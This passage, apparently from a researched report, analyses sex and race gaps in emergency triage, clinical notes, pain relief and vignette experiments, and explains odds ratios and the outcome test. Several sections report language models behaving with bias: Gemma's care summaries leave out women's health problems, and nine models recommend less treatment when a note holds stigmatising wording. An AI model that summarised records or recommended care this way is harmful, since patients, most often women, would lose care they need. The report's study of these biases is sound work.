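Only the quotations suggest more doubt about women, and the difference is modest. If 30% of men's notes contained a quotation, an odds ratio of 1.22 would put the share for women at about 34%. Quotations and evidentials are also the weakest of that study's three measures. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 13 million notes, 1.7 million of them from emergency departments, in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*. They dropped both measures because doctors often use quotations and evidentials without meaning to express doubt.

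The lower rate of flagged notes for women in New York probably reflects why people came in more than how staff wrote about each sex. (Apakama and colleagues report the men's rate, and the women's follows from the totals.) GPT-4 flagged 32.2% of notes about substance use and 27.0% of notes about homeless patients, and the comparison between women and men did not adjust for either. One of the flagged phrases was "snorting and injecting heroin to cope with pain", which a doctor treating that patient would need to know. If more of the men had problems with drugs or housing, their notes would attract more flags even if staff wrote about both sexes the same way. However, among patients with a substance use disorder, Himmelstein and colleagues also found that women's notes were less likely to contain stigmatising terms, by 1.1 percentage points.

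The racial difference is larger and more consistent. In the study of 13 million notes, the odds that a note contained a term undermining the patient's credibility were 1.29 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, after adjustment for gender, insurance, diagnoses and department. Lee and colleagues found a ratio of 1.21 in 54,936 admission notes and saw no sign that this gap differed between women and men.

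How often doctors' notes appear to express doubt depends almost entirely on how doubt is defined. Lee and colleagues found it in 71% of notes, mostly because doctors routinely write "denies" and "reports". Beach and colleagues counted only more explicit terms and found them in 0.82% of notes. They think these terms are a small part of the total, since doctors can convey doubt in subtler ways. They may be right, but a reader can learn very little about any one patient from a word that appears in nearly half of all notes.

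### "Anxious" and other emotional words

A note that focuses on the patient's feelings can draw a reader's attention away from a physical cause, even if it expresses no doubt. In *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, Markowitz (2022) used a program that counts words from fixed lists to examine 1.85 million notes on critical care patients at a Boston hospital. He adjusted for the patient, the diagnosis and the person who wrote the note. Negative emotion words made up 1.41% of the text about women and 1.39% of the text about men. Words for parts of the body made up 1.86% for women and 1.90% for men.

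With so many notes, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are tiny. The average note had 271 words, so the gap in negative emotion words is about one extra word in every 18 notes about women. The word list also includes "pain" and "grimacing" as negative emotion, so a higher score for women could mean that staff recorded more of their pain, which is nearly the opposite of dismissing it.

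Markowitz's examples are more vivid than his averages. One woman's note describes her as extremely anxious, crying and "very worked up", while the note for a man with a similar diagnosis and the same caregiver records "5/10 incisional pain". But these are two patients picked from a very large archive, and the woman's note may well describe her accurately.

*Sex differences in documented clinical features of memory clinic patients* found that clinic letters mentioned stress about 2.4 times as often for women. The researchers could not tell whether women had more stress, talked about it more, or saw clinicians who recorded it more thoroughly. A label such as "anxious" may also come from the patient. In the VIRGO interviews, younger women with heart attacks were more likely than men to have blamed their symptoms on stress or anxiety. If a nurse writes that down, the note reports what the patient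 said but may still mislead the next reader.

### What word counts miss

Researchers know much less about nurses' notes than about doctors'. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a 2024 review, found three studies of physicians' notes and one of nurses' notes. In New York, GPT-4 flagged 9.4% of physicians' notes and only about 4 to 5% of nurses'. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, which covers 15 million notes, found stigmatising terms in 0.9% of emergency department notes. None of these studies analysed triage notes separately. Triage notes are short, so words that openly express doubt may be even rarer in them.

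The bigger problem is that counting words cannot detect an omission. The most serious omission in the line about anxiety is the heavy arm, which no word list would find. Researchers would need to compare the note with a recording of the conversation.

Researchers can test for omissions more easily when software writes the text, because they control everything it reads. Hospitals and care services already use language models to summarise long records. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from a London council's files, 361 about women and 256 about men, and made a copy of each with the gender changed. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were BART and T5, both from 2019, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024.

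Llama 3 showed no significant difference between women and men on any measure. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms in its summaries about men. Its summary for one man admitted after a fall listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but when the same record described a woman, the summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Another man, aged 78, was described as having "a complex medical history", while the summary of the same record for a woman described her as "living alone in a town house". The word "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

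Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men. The four models together produced only 18 diagnoses that were not in the original records, so the difference arose mainly because Gemma left things out for women.

The older models differed in less predictable ways. BART used "emotional" more for women but "anxious" more for men.

Both 2024 models were small and newer ones have replaced them, so neither result can substitute for a test of the model a hospital uses. Llama 3 may also have had an advantage, because Rickman used it to tidy the records and swap the genders before any model summarised them. Nobody in the study made a care decision, so Rickman did not test whether the summaries affect the help people are offered, though a manager who reads about a complex medical history may well offer more than one who reads about a town house.

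### Does the wording change the next decision?

Experiments with clinicians suggest that wording can affect treatment. In 2018 Anna Goddu and colleagues wrote two notes, one neutral and one using stigmatising language, about the same imaginary man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. According to a summary by Himmelstein and colleagues, clinicians who read the stigmatising note chose less aggressive pain treatment and more often reported negative attitudes. Because the patient was a man, the experiment did not test whether the same language does more harm to women.

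Evidence from real records is harder to interpret. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* covered 29,005 patients and found that those with a higher share of negative sentences in their notes were more likely to have a schizophrenia diagnosis. The negative sentences may have influenced the diagnosis, or severe symptoms may have led to both.

Language models also respond to wording. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models notes about imaginary patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm. They replaced neutral phrases with up to 21 phrases doubting, blaming or disparaging the patient, and separately varied details such as name, age, gender and race.

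Every model tended to recommend less intensive treatment when the note contained stigmatising language, and a single sentence could shift the decisions. Phrases that expressed doubt had the largest effect on treatment, and fibromyalgia was the condition most affected. The wording affected decisions far more than the patient's gender or race did. A model can therefore look fair in a test that changes only "he" and "she" but still recommend less treatment for a patient whose nurse wrote "insists".

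Huang and colleagues say that they changed only the framing and not the clinical facts, but this is not quite true of every phrase. One neutral version says that a patient has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them, while the stigmatising version calls him "narcotic dependent" and says he is in the emergency department frequently. The second version leaves out useful clinical information, so part of the effect may come from missing facts. Their test also concerned treatment, not urgency. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) examined triage using positive and negative versions of 32 patient characteristics, and reports that these descriptions influenced the models' decisions.

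### What the next reader inherits

According to *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors*, clinicians write only 18% of inpatient notes from scratch, and most of the rest is copied from earlier notes or inserted automatically. A label from the first hour can therefore reappear for days, and a reader may mistake the repetition for agreement among several colleagues.

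Women also have longer records. *Call me Dr Ishmael*, a study of 730,968 emergency visits, found a median of 234 earlier notes on file for women and 134 for men. Even if the same share of notes, say 1%, contained a phrase expressing doubt for both sexes, a doctor could read two or three such phrases about a woman with 234 notes and one or two about a man with 134. The extra notes may also contain useful history.

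If the record of the woman with the heavy arm says only that her chest feels "heavy" and that she is anxious and sleeping badly, the next doctor has less reason to ask about her arm. To a researcher or a language model working from the record, she will look like an anxious patient whose arm felt fine, and a less urgent triage level will look correct.

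## Triage levels, waiting times and deaths in hospital records

Hospital records usually include a patient's triage level, the time she saw a doctor and whether she left the hospital alive, but they omit much of what she told the nurse. Researchers have compared these details for millions of visits. In most studies of chest pain, nurses gave women less urgent levels than men, while most studies of what happened after triage found that men did worse than women at the same level. Both findings can be true, although they seem to contradict each other.

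### Heart attacks and chest pain

Mnatzaganian, Braitberg and colleagues (2016), in *Sex differences in in-hospital mortality following a first acute myocardial infarction*, studied 4,859 people diagnosed with a first heart attack at three emergency departments in Victoria, Australia, between 2008 and 2014. Triage nurses put 69% of the men and 54% of the women in the two most urgent of five levels. Women waited a mean of 63 minutes for a doctor, and men 43. A few very long waits pull both means up, so the typical patient probably waited less.

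The women were older than the men on average, and fewer of them had chest pain. The researchers did not adjust the triage levels or waits for symptoms, but they did split the patients at the age of 50:

| | Men, 50 or under | Women, 50 or under | Men, 51 or over | Women, 51 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 647 | 175 | 2,646 | 1,391 |
| Mean age | 43.4 | 43.6 | 67.9 | 73.8 |
| Chest pain as main symptom | 86% | 84% | 80% | 71% |
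| Arrived within an hour of onset | 21% | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| Two most urgent levels | 77% | 65% | 67% | 53% |
| Mean wait for a doctor | 31 min | 49 min | 46 min | 65 min |

The younger women and men had the same average age and were almost equally likely to have chest pain, so neither age nor a lack of chest pain can explain much of the 12-percentage-point gap in urgent levels. Other differences might explain some of it. Fewer of the younger women arrived within an hour of their first symptoms, and a nurse may reasonably worry less about pain that began yesterday. The researchers also had no information on other illnesses, or on which patients had ST-segment elevation, which calls for immediate treatment. If more of the men had it, more of them would rightly have been given priority.

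The later study *Sex disparities in the assessment and outcomes of chest pain presentations* (Mnatzaganian, Hiller and colleagues, 2020) analysed 76,216 visits by 54,138 adults to three emergency departments in Melbourne for chest pain from any non-traumatic cause. After adjustment for other recorded differences, women had 18% lower odds than men of an urgent triage level and 16% lower odds of seeing a doctor within an hour. Their odds of a troponin test were 20% lower, and their odds of dying in hospital were about a third higher. The analysis accounted for repeat visits by the same person, but not for anything missing from the routine databases, such as how a patient described the pain.

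American results for younger adults point the same way. In a 2022 study by Darcy Banco and colleagues, summarised by the medical education outlet PAINWeek, nurses triaged 19.1% of women and 23.3% of men with chest pain as emergencies. Staff performed an electrocardiogram on 74.2% of the women and 78.8% of the men. These are raw percentages, and young men with chest pain are more likely than young women to be having a heart attack. The study cannot show whether the women came to harm, because it had no data on what happened to the patients later, according to TCTMD's *Acute MI Workup in Emergency Departments Varies by Sex and Race*.

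In *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2026) linked emergency, hospital and death records for 64,404 adults who came to emergency departments in Western Australia with chest pain between 2016 and 2020. Under Australian guidance, nurses should assign level 2 to chest pain that is probably cardiac, and about 85% of both women and men received that level. Nurses gave level 1 to 2.0% of men and 0.9% of women, and level 3 or 4 to 12.2% of men and 14.2% of women.

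The gap remained when the researchers paired each woman with a man of similar age and medical history. But among these matched patients with chest pain, the men were about twice as likely as the women to die or be diagnosed with an acute coronary syndrome within 30 days (9.0% versus 4.4%). A nurse who judged everyone's risk correctly would therefore have given men somewhat more urgent levels.

Whether that is bias depends on what counts as a clinical reason for treating patients differently. One could argue that a doubled risk is such a reason, and that a small gap in triage levels is therefore accurate. One could also argue that other women's low average risk doesn't help a woman who is having a heart attack, and that a nurse should rely on the patient's symptoms and electrocardiogram. Hospital records can't show which view is right, but they do show that a gap in triage levels, even after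 matching for age and illness, is not enough to establish that nurses underestimated women's risk.

### All complaints together

*Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) looked beyond chest pain, using 389,835 visits to a Boston hospital. The records came from a public database that other researchers also use to build prediction software. Men's odds of receiving ESI level 1 or 2 were 1.16 times women's. At that ratio, if nurses gave those levels to 36 out of 100 women, they would give them to 39 or 40 out of 100 comparable men.

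Coggan and colleagues adjusted more thoroughly than most such studies, matching patients on complaint, pain score, vital signs, time and means of arrival, and recent hospital visits. But they do not list age among the matching variables for triage, and patients in their seventies at this hospital had about twice the odds of an urgent level as patients under 30. If the men who came were older than the women, part of the 1.16 is due to age.

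They also left pregnancy and vaginal bleeding out of the matching, since no man could have either complaint, so a woman who came in bleeding could have been matched with a man who had a quite different problem. Both choices make the size of the gap between women and men uncertain. The gap between Black and white patients was larger. Black patients had 0.76 times white patients' odds of being assigned an urgent level.

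Men in Boston also had 1.16 times women's odds of hospital admission, after further adjustment for triage level and other illnesses, and they were less likely to have a long stay in the emergency department. Doctors may have taken men's complaints more seriously, or the men may have been sicker in ways the database did not record.

Patients wait at several stages, and a delay at one need not mean a delay at the others. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* (Hindiyeh, Kurd and colleagues, 2026) measured only the wait between arrival and seeing the triage nurse at a Jerusalem hospital. Over 30,447 visits, that wait averaged 10.9 minutes for women and 10.3 for men, a difference of 36 seconds that the researchers sensibly call clinically unimportant. They cite earlier work elsewhere in which men reached a clinician sooner, so any meaningful delay for women may come after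 triage.

Their paper's figures for triage levels are contradictory, so they can't be relied on. One passage puts 5.6% of women and 10.1% of men in ESI levels 4 and 5, and another puts 92.7% of women and 89.5% of men there.

### Men's higher death rates in the Netherlands

*Sex differences in clinical presentation and risk stratification in the emergency department* (Candel, Dap and colleagues, 2022) covers 148,825 adult visits to three Dutch emergency departments, which used the Manchester Triage System or a Dutch equivalent. Nurses put 4.7% of men and 3.7% of women in the most urgent category. Men were also very slightly more common in the least urgent category, while women were more common in the category just above it. This resembles the concentration of women at level 3 in Bordeaux.

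In-hospital mortality was 2.2% for men and 1.7% for women. After adjustment, men's odds of dying were 1.34 times women's. Men had a higher death rate in every triage category, including the most urgent (16.0% of men and 12.2% of women) and the least urgent (0.52% and 0.46%). Admissions to intensive or intermediate care followed the same pattern.

The researchers also compared deaths by complaint:

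| Complaint | Adjusted deaths, men | Adjusted deaths, women |
|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Collapse | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Feeling unwell | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Abdominal pain | 1.6% | 0.85% |
| Trauma | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Chest pain | 1.0% | 0.70% |
| Headache | 0.86% | 1.9% |
| Palpitations | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Arm or leg problems | 0.34% | 0.33% |
| Wounds | 0.09% | 0.12% |

If women's "atypical" symptoms often hid serious illness, women who came in feeling unwell, short of breath or with palpitations should have been in more danger than men with the same complaint. Candel and colleagues expected this, but the rows for vague complaints show the reverse. This doesn't rule out missed diagnoses in particular diseases, such as heart attacks, because each complaint covers many causes. But it makes it unlikely that hidden illness is killing large numbers of women across the whole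 department.

The database had no direct information on patients' other illnesses, so the researchers adjusted for the number of tests and specialist consultations as a substitute. Staff order these after triage, partly according to how ill they think the patient is. If staff underestimated how ill women were and ordered fewer tests for them, the adjustment could hide some of the consequences. The researchers also had to assume that patients who went home did not die, although similar shares of women (5.4%) and men (5.3%) returned within a week.

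### Why equal treatment can produce unequal outcomes

Comparing deaths within each triage category is an outcome test, a method the economist Gary Becker proposed for mortgage lending. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones, the Black applicants it accepts should default less often than the white ones. By the same logic, the higher death rates among Dutch men would mean that men had to be sicker than women to reach the same triage level, and that nurses were therefore undertriaging them.

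That reading may be wrong, because average outcomes within a triage level can differ between women and men even when nurses apply the same threshold to everyone. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem.

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women come in with chest pain, and that their chances of having a heart attack are as follows:

| Chance of a heart attack | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
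| 1% | 200 | 600 |
| 4% | 400 | 100 |
| 6% | 200 | 200 |
| 20% | 200 | 100 |

The nurses put everyone with at least a 5% chance of a heart attack in level 2 and everyone else in level 3, whatever their sex. Level 2 then contains 400 men, of whom 52 are having a heart attack (12 of the 200 at 6% and 40 of the 200 at 20%). The same calculation for women gives 32 out of 300.

Now suppose that the nurses do treat women unfairly, and wrongly put half of the women with a 6% chance in level 3:

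| | Heart attacks in level 2 | Heart attacks in level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, 5% rule | 52 of 400 (13.0%) | 18 of 600 (3.0%) |
| Women, same 5% rule | 32 of 300 (10.7%) | 10 of 700 (1.4%) |
| Women, with 100 wrongly placed in level 3 | 26 of 200 (13.0%) | 16 of 800 (2.0%) |

A researcher who saw only these percentages would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases. When the nurses are fair, the outcome test suggests that they undertriage men. When they undertriage 100 women, the test shows no difference in level 2 and still suggests that they undertriage men in level 3.

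The Western Australian data probably contain this problem. Based on the counts Stewart and colleagues published, 9.4% of men and 4.6% of women in level 2 had an acute coronary syndrome or died within 30 days, compared with 2.5% and 1.4% in level 3. Level 2 held 85% of patients, from young people with a strained muscle to people having a heart attack, so the average risk of women and men within it could differ considerably. We can't conclude from these percentages that nurses were too strict with men, or from the less urgent levels given to women that nurses were too strict with them.

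The test can still detect very strong bias. Bias against women keeps some higher-risk women out of the more urgent level, which raises the event rate among women at each level. In the example, it raised the rate in level 3 from 1.4% to 2.0%. Very strong bias would push women's rates above men's, which neither the Dutch nor the Western Australian researchers found in their main comparisons. Moderate bias could easily be present in both sets of records.

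### Mistriage in five million American visits

A different method is to decide afterwards what level each patient should have had. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, did this for 5,315,176 visits to 21 hospitals in northern California. A panel of doctors and nurses wrote rules based on what happened to patients in the department. A level 3 patient, for example, counted as undertriaged if she needed a lifesaving intervention or certain critical drugs, and as overtriaged if she needed fewer than two kinds of resource.

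By these rules, nurses undertriaged 3.0% of women and 3.7% of men, and overtriaged 28.3% of women and 29.7% of men. After adjustment for age, vital signs, other illnesses, hospital and several other characteristics, women's risk of undertriage was 0.81 times that of men, and their risk of overtriage was 0.94 times that of men. This is the largest study of the question.

Women can have a lower undertriage rate than men even if nurses recognise serious illness equally well in both. Suppose that 5% of men and 4% of women need critical treatment, and that nurses miss a third of these patients in each sex. They would then undertriage about 1.7% of all men and 1.3% of all women, a ratio of 0.8. Both assumptions are realistic, since nurses in California missed about a third of patients who needed critical treatment, and men in the Netherlands needed intensive care more often than women. To show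 whether nurses missed a larger share of one sex, the researchers would have to report the share missed among critically ill women and critically ill men separately.

The rules also depend on the care patients later received. If nobody recognised a woman's illness, she received no critical treatment, and the rules would count her level 3 rating as correct. Sax and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules could not capture pain, distress or confusion, all of which can justify level 2 on the ESI.

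### Counting back from the patients who were ill

Researchers can avoid the problem of different average risks by starting with patients who turned out to be seriously ill and checking what triage level they had received. Mnatzaganian and colleagues did this for heart attacks in Victoria and found that women fared worse. Stewart and colleagues compared 1,213 women with 1,213 men of similar age and medical history, all of whom had an acute coronary syndrome or died within 30 days, and reported no statistically significant difference in triage levels.

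That is a fair description of the levels overall, but nurses had given the least urgent ones, 3 and 4, to more of these women (44, or 3.6%) than men (28, or 2.3%). With only 72 such patients, the gap could easily be chance, but it could also be a real disadvantage for women that the study was too small to confirm.

The difference between the two states is much larger than the difference between the sexes within either. In Western Australia, 96% of all the women who had an event and 97% of the men had received level 1 or 2. In Victoria, only 54% of the women with heart attacks and 69% of the men had. This is partly because everyone in the Western Australian study came in with chest pain. But 84% of the younger women in Victoria had chest pain too, and only 65% of them received one of the top two levels. Nurses in Western Australia seem to have followed the guidance and put almost anyone with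 chest pain at level 2. With a firm default like this, nurses have less need to decide whether a pain is typical, and their expectations about women have less influence on the level they assign.

This method also misses some cases, because it includes only patients whose illness was eventually diagnosed. A woman who survived a heart attack that nobody recognised appears in the records as having had harmless chest pain.

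### The headache exception

Headache was the only common complaint in the Dutch data for which women clearly had a higher death rate than men. Wounds also show a higher rate for women, but that comparison rests on the deaths of roughly three women and four men. For headache, the percentages correspond to about 27 deaths among 1,435 women and 9 among 1,068 men. Candel and colleagues give a margin of only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points around the women's rate of 1.9%, which is far too narrow for 27 deaths. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that women's risk could be anywhere from slightly higher than men's to more than four times as high.

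Candel and colleagues suggest that the cause may be subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that often starts with a sudden, severe headache and is more common in women. They could not check this because they had no data on strokes among the headache patients. The Californian records make the suggestion plausible. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, found 915 patients with this kind of bleed, of whom 554 (61%) were women.

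A higher death rate among women with headaches therefore doesn't establish that nurses took them less seriously, because it may only mean that women's headaches are more often caused by a haemorrhage. In that case, a nurse who gave women and men with headaches the same triage level would underestimate the women's risk on average, which is the reverse of the situation with chest pain.

Nurses do often underestimate these haemorrhages. In California, they assigned level 3 to 39% of the patients with one, and fewer than half of the patients had headache listed as a main complaint. Sax and colleagues do not report the levels by sex. But since most of the patients were women, poor recognition of this disease harms more women than men, even if nurses treat both sexes alike.

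### Whether death is the right measure

Even if researchers could solve all these problems, studying deaths would show them only a small part of what triage does. About 98% of the Dutch patients survived, and for most of them the triage level affected how long they were in pain or frightened and how soon they had a diagnosis. A twisted ovary, for instance, rarely kills anyone, but a woman who waits too long for surgery may lose the ovary and still count as a success in a study of deaths.

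The 2025 Californian study gives some idea of how much a wrong triage level delays care. For patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, doctors ordered a brain scan after about 15 minutes if nurses had undertriaged them and 13 minutes if not, a difference that probably matters little. They ordered drugs to lower blood pressure after 118 minutes for undertriaged patients and 85 minutes for the others. Undertriaged patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, the main artery from the heart, spent 359 minutes in the department before moving on to further care, compared with 295 minutes for those given the correct level. The researchers cite estimates that some of these tears kill 0.5% to 2% of patients each hour.

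Undertriage made almost no difference for heart attacks with ST-segment elevation. Nurses in these hospitals follow a protocol for suspected heart attacks, and staff typically ordered an electrocardiogram within five minutes whatever the triage level. ACP Hospitalist's *Acute chest pain in women vs men treated differently* (2023) describes a statewide study of people who came by ambulance with chest pain. Women had higher mortality than men from this type of heart attack but better outcomes when the pain had another cause. Where hospitals have a fast protocol, the triage level is unlikely to be the main reason for women's deaths from these heart attacks.

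Delays before women reach care may matter more. *Sex differences in ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction patients* (2025) puts the extra delay for women at about 2.4 minutes, or 1% of the total time the heart muscle goes without enough blood. It also cites earlier research in which women's longer total delay came from the time they took to reach care. Women in Victoria also took longer to arrive, but the researchers there found no link between arriving within an hour and surviving.

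Mnatzaganian and colleagues also found no link between the wait for a doctor and survival, but this is weak evidence that waiting is harmless. Nurses send the sickest patients in first, so the people most likely to die have the shortest waits. After adjusting for age, symptoms, triage level and type of ward, they found that women's odds of dying in hospital were 1.6 times men's. Because they adjusted for triage level, that figure leaves out any harm caused by a wrong level. They say the problem lay mostly in general medical wards, where women's odds of dying were 1.89 times men's, rather than in coronary or intensive care, where the ratio was 1.5 and could have been due to chance. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that the wards differed.

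A study of deaths leaves out other outcomes, most obviously pain. In the Dutch records, 7.6% of women and 5.8% of men reported severe pain, although staff had recorded no pain score for about half of the patients. In *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing of Prehospital and Emergency Department Pain* (2025), the median wait for pain relief was 76 minutes for women and 57 for men. After adjustment for ESI level, first pain score, means of arrival and any pain relief in the ambulance, women waited 13% longer.

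Much of that 13% may be due to age. The adjusted gap between women and men was 1% among younger adults, which could be chance, and 5% among older adults. Older patients of both sexes waited longer, and the women were probably older on average, so combining the two age groups makes the gap look bigger.

The gap was much wider among patients who had already received pain relief in the ambulance. Women in this group waited a median of 72 minutes for their next dose, compared with 30 minutes for men. The adjusted difference was 59% in younger adults and 28% in older ones, so age cannot explain it. The first dose may have worked better for women, or staff may have responded more slowly when women said they were still in pain. The main comparison adjusts for triage level, so it leaves out any extra delay caused by nurses giving women in pain less urgent levels.

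## Experiments in which only the patient's sex changes

Hospital records can't show how staff would have treated the same patient if she had been a man. Researchers can get closer to an answer by writing a vignette, a short description of an imaginary patient, and randomly assigning each nurse or doctor to read the female or the male version.

Suppose 400 nurses take part, and 200 are randomly assigned to each version. Cautious and experienced nurses should then be spread roughly evenly between the two groups. If 120 of the nurses who see the woman and 150 of those who see the man choose an urgent level, differences between the nurses are unlikely to be the reason. The symptoms are identical too, so the remaining explanations are chance and the patient's sex as the nurses perceived it.

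Participants have to infer the patient's sex from something, such as a name, a face or a voice, and a face also conveys age, worry and much else. Changing only the name avoids that problem, but participants may barely notice it. *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain*, a 2024 review, found that gender influenced students' judgments of pain in eight of nine studies. In the ninth, students watched a video of a child having a needle put into a vein. The child could pass for either sex, and the researchers changed only the name. Gender may matter less when the patient is a child, or the students may have barely noticed the name.

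A vignette also fixes what the patient says, but real patients may answer differently depending on who asks. *“Brave Men” and “Emotional Women”*, a review of research on chronic pain, describes laboratory experiments in which people tended to tolerate more pain, or report less, when the experimenter was of the opposite sex. The effect was stronger in men.

Simulated calls are more realistic than written cases, but each one needs a trained experimenter, which keeps samples small. In *Emergency medical triage decisions are swayed by computer-manipulated cues of physical dominance*, 34 doctors and 50 call operators in Dijon took a simulated call from the parent of a two-year-old having convulsions. They asked their own questions, as they would on a real call, and the researchers varied only how physically dominant the caller's voice sounded.

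### The French chest pain experiment

Coisy and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to ordinary triage. They showed the same chest pain case to 1,563 people: 777 emergency doctors, 180 doctors in training and 606 nurses. Each person saw one of eight images of a woman or a man of white, Black, North African or Southeast Asian appearance, and chose a priority from 1 (immediate treatment) to 5 (able to wait up to two hours). The researchers counted levels 1 and 2 as emergencies.

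Among respondents who saw a man, 62% rated the case as an emergency, compared with 49% of those who saw a woman, a difference of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 18). Respondents also rated Black patients' cases as emergencies less often than white patients' cases (47% against 58%). Results for the other two groups did not clearly differ from those for white patients.

This is strong evidence that looking like a woman can make a patient's triage level less urgent even when her symptoms match a man's. The effect may not be the same size in other cases, though. Of all respondents, 44% chose level 2 and 34% chose level 3, so the case was close to the line between an emergency and a non-emergency. Slight doubt about the patient can change many answers in such a case, but would change far fewer if the patient were obviously dying or obviously well. A firm default for chest pain,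 such as the one Stewart and colleagues describe in Western Australia, would also leave less room for doubt.

The images are another limitation. Each combination of sex and ethnic appearance had only one image, so a worried expression in that image could affect the group's result. The comparison between women and men is more reliable because it averages over four images of each.

### How a six-point gap became "40% less likely"

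Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, studied a decision made well after triage. In cardiac catheterisation, a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it and its arteries. The researchers recruited 720 primary care doctors at two American medical meetings and told them the study was about clinical decisions, without mentioning race or sex.

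Each doctor watched a recorded interview with an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Eight actors played the patient, one for each combination of race (Black or white), sex and age (55 or 70). They wore identical gowns, followed the same scripts and made the same hand movements. The researchers also varied the type of pain, the patient's risk factors and the result of an exercise stress test. This made 144 versions of the case in all, and five doctors saw each one.

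Doctors referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women for catheterisation. By coincidence, they also referred 90.6% of white patients and 84.7% of Black patients. The paper summarised both gaps as an odds ratio of 0.6, and newspapers reported that women and Black patients were 40% less likely to be referred. *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), an article for clinicians, also stated that women "received 60% of the referrals" given to men.

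An odds ratio compares odds, and odds are the number of times something happens for each time it does not. The calculation for this experiment goes as follows:

1. Doctors referred 90.6% of the men and did not refer 9.4%, so the men's odds were 90.6 ÷ 9.4, or 9.64.
2. They referred 84.7% of the women and did not refer 15.3%, so the women's odds were 84.7 ÷ 15.3, or 5.54.
3. The odds ratio is 5.54 ÷ 9.64, or 0.57, which rounds to the published 0.6.
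4. The ratio of the percentages is 84.7 ÷ 90.6, or 0.93, so women were about 7% less likely than men to be referred.

To convert an odds ratio back into a percentage, a reader needs to know the men's percentage. Multiplying the men's odds by the odds ratio gives the women's odds, and dividing the women's odds by one plus the women's odds gives the women's percentage. An odds ratio of 0.6 can then mean quite different things:

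| Men's percentage | Women's percentage at an odds ratio of 0.6 | How much less likely for women |
|---|---|---|
| 90.6% | 85.3% | 6% |
| 62% | 49.5% | 20% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 38% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 40% |

The odds ratio can fairly be read as "40% less likely" only when the event is rare. The second row nearly matches the French result, which has an odds ratio of 0.59. The French and American experiments therefore have nearly the same odds ratio, although the gap was 13 percentage points in one and 6 in the other. Odds ratios in audits of triage records or software need the same conversion, because urgent levels are often common.

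Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch published a correction in the same journal that July. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) explains that they objected to the averaging of white and Black women's results as well as to the odds ratio. Doctors had referred 91% of white men, white women and Black men alike, but 78% of Black women, so the average made it look as if doctors referred women in general less often than men. They also pointed out that catheterisation is not always the best care, so a lower referral rate does not necessarily mean worse treatment.

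According to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, Schulman and his co-authors conceded that the odds ratios had probably caused confusion. The journal's editors took responsibility for the exaggerated coverage and wrote that the evidence of racism and sexism "in this study was overstated". The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists replied that the lower rate for Black women mattered regardless of the reporting. His objection was reasonable, because a 13-point gap is as large as the gap between women and men in the French experiment.

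The corrected reading is also uncertain. The estimate for white women is compatible with a referral rate from about 83% to 95%, so the experiment doesn't establish that doctors treated white women and white men equally. The test of whether the effect of sex depended on race fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P=0.06). Only two actors played all the Black women. Adjusting for the doctors' ratings of each patient's personality did not change the main result, but those ratings may have missed something about the two actors' performances.

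### Pain in the records and pain in the experiment

*Sex bias in pain management decisions* (2024), by Mika Guzikevits and colleagues, combines hospital records with an experiment. The records are 21,851 discharge notes of emergency patients who came in with pain. According to a news report in Science (2024), more than 17,000 of these patients were in Israel and more than 4,000 were in the United States.

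Both female and male doctors were less likely to prescribe pain relief to women than to men. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' own pain scores and for many characteristics of the patients, doctors and departments.

*The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia*, a 2026 study of 106,888 helicopter rescue missions, suggests that clinicians may overestimate the risk that opioids will cause nausea or slowed breathing in women. That cannot fully explain the difference in the emergency departments, because Healio's *Women less likely to be prescribed pain medications* (2024) reports that women received fewer prescriptions for both opioids and other painkillers.

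Nurses were also 10% less likely to record a pain score for women, and women spent 30 minutes longer in the emergency department. King's College London's *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men* specifies that these were triage nurses. A missing score makes it easier for the next person to overlook how much pain a patient is in. It also weakens the researchers' adjustment, since they could not compare patients by unrecorded scores.

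The 30 minutes covers the whole visit, not just the wait for a doctor. A woman with abdominal pain, for instance, may need a pregnancy test and a pelvic scan, which both take time. Probably little of the delay arises before triage, since Hindiyeh and colleagues found almost no difference at that stage in Jerusalem.

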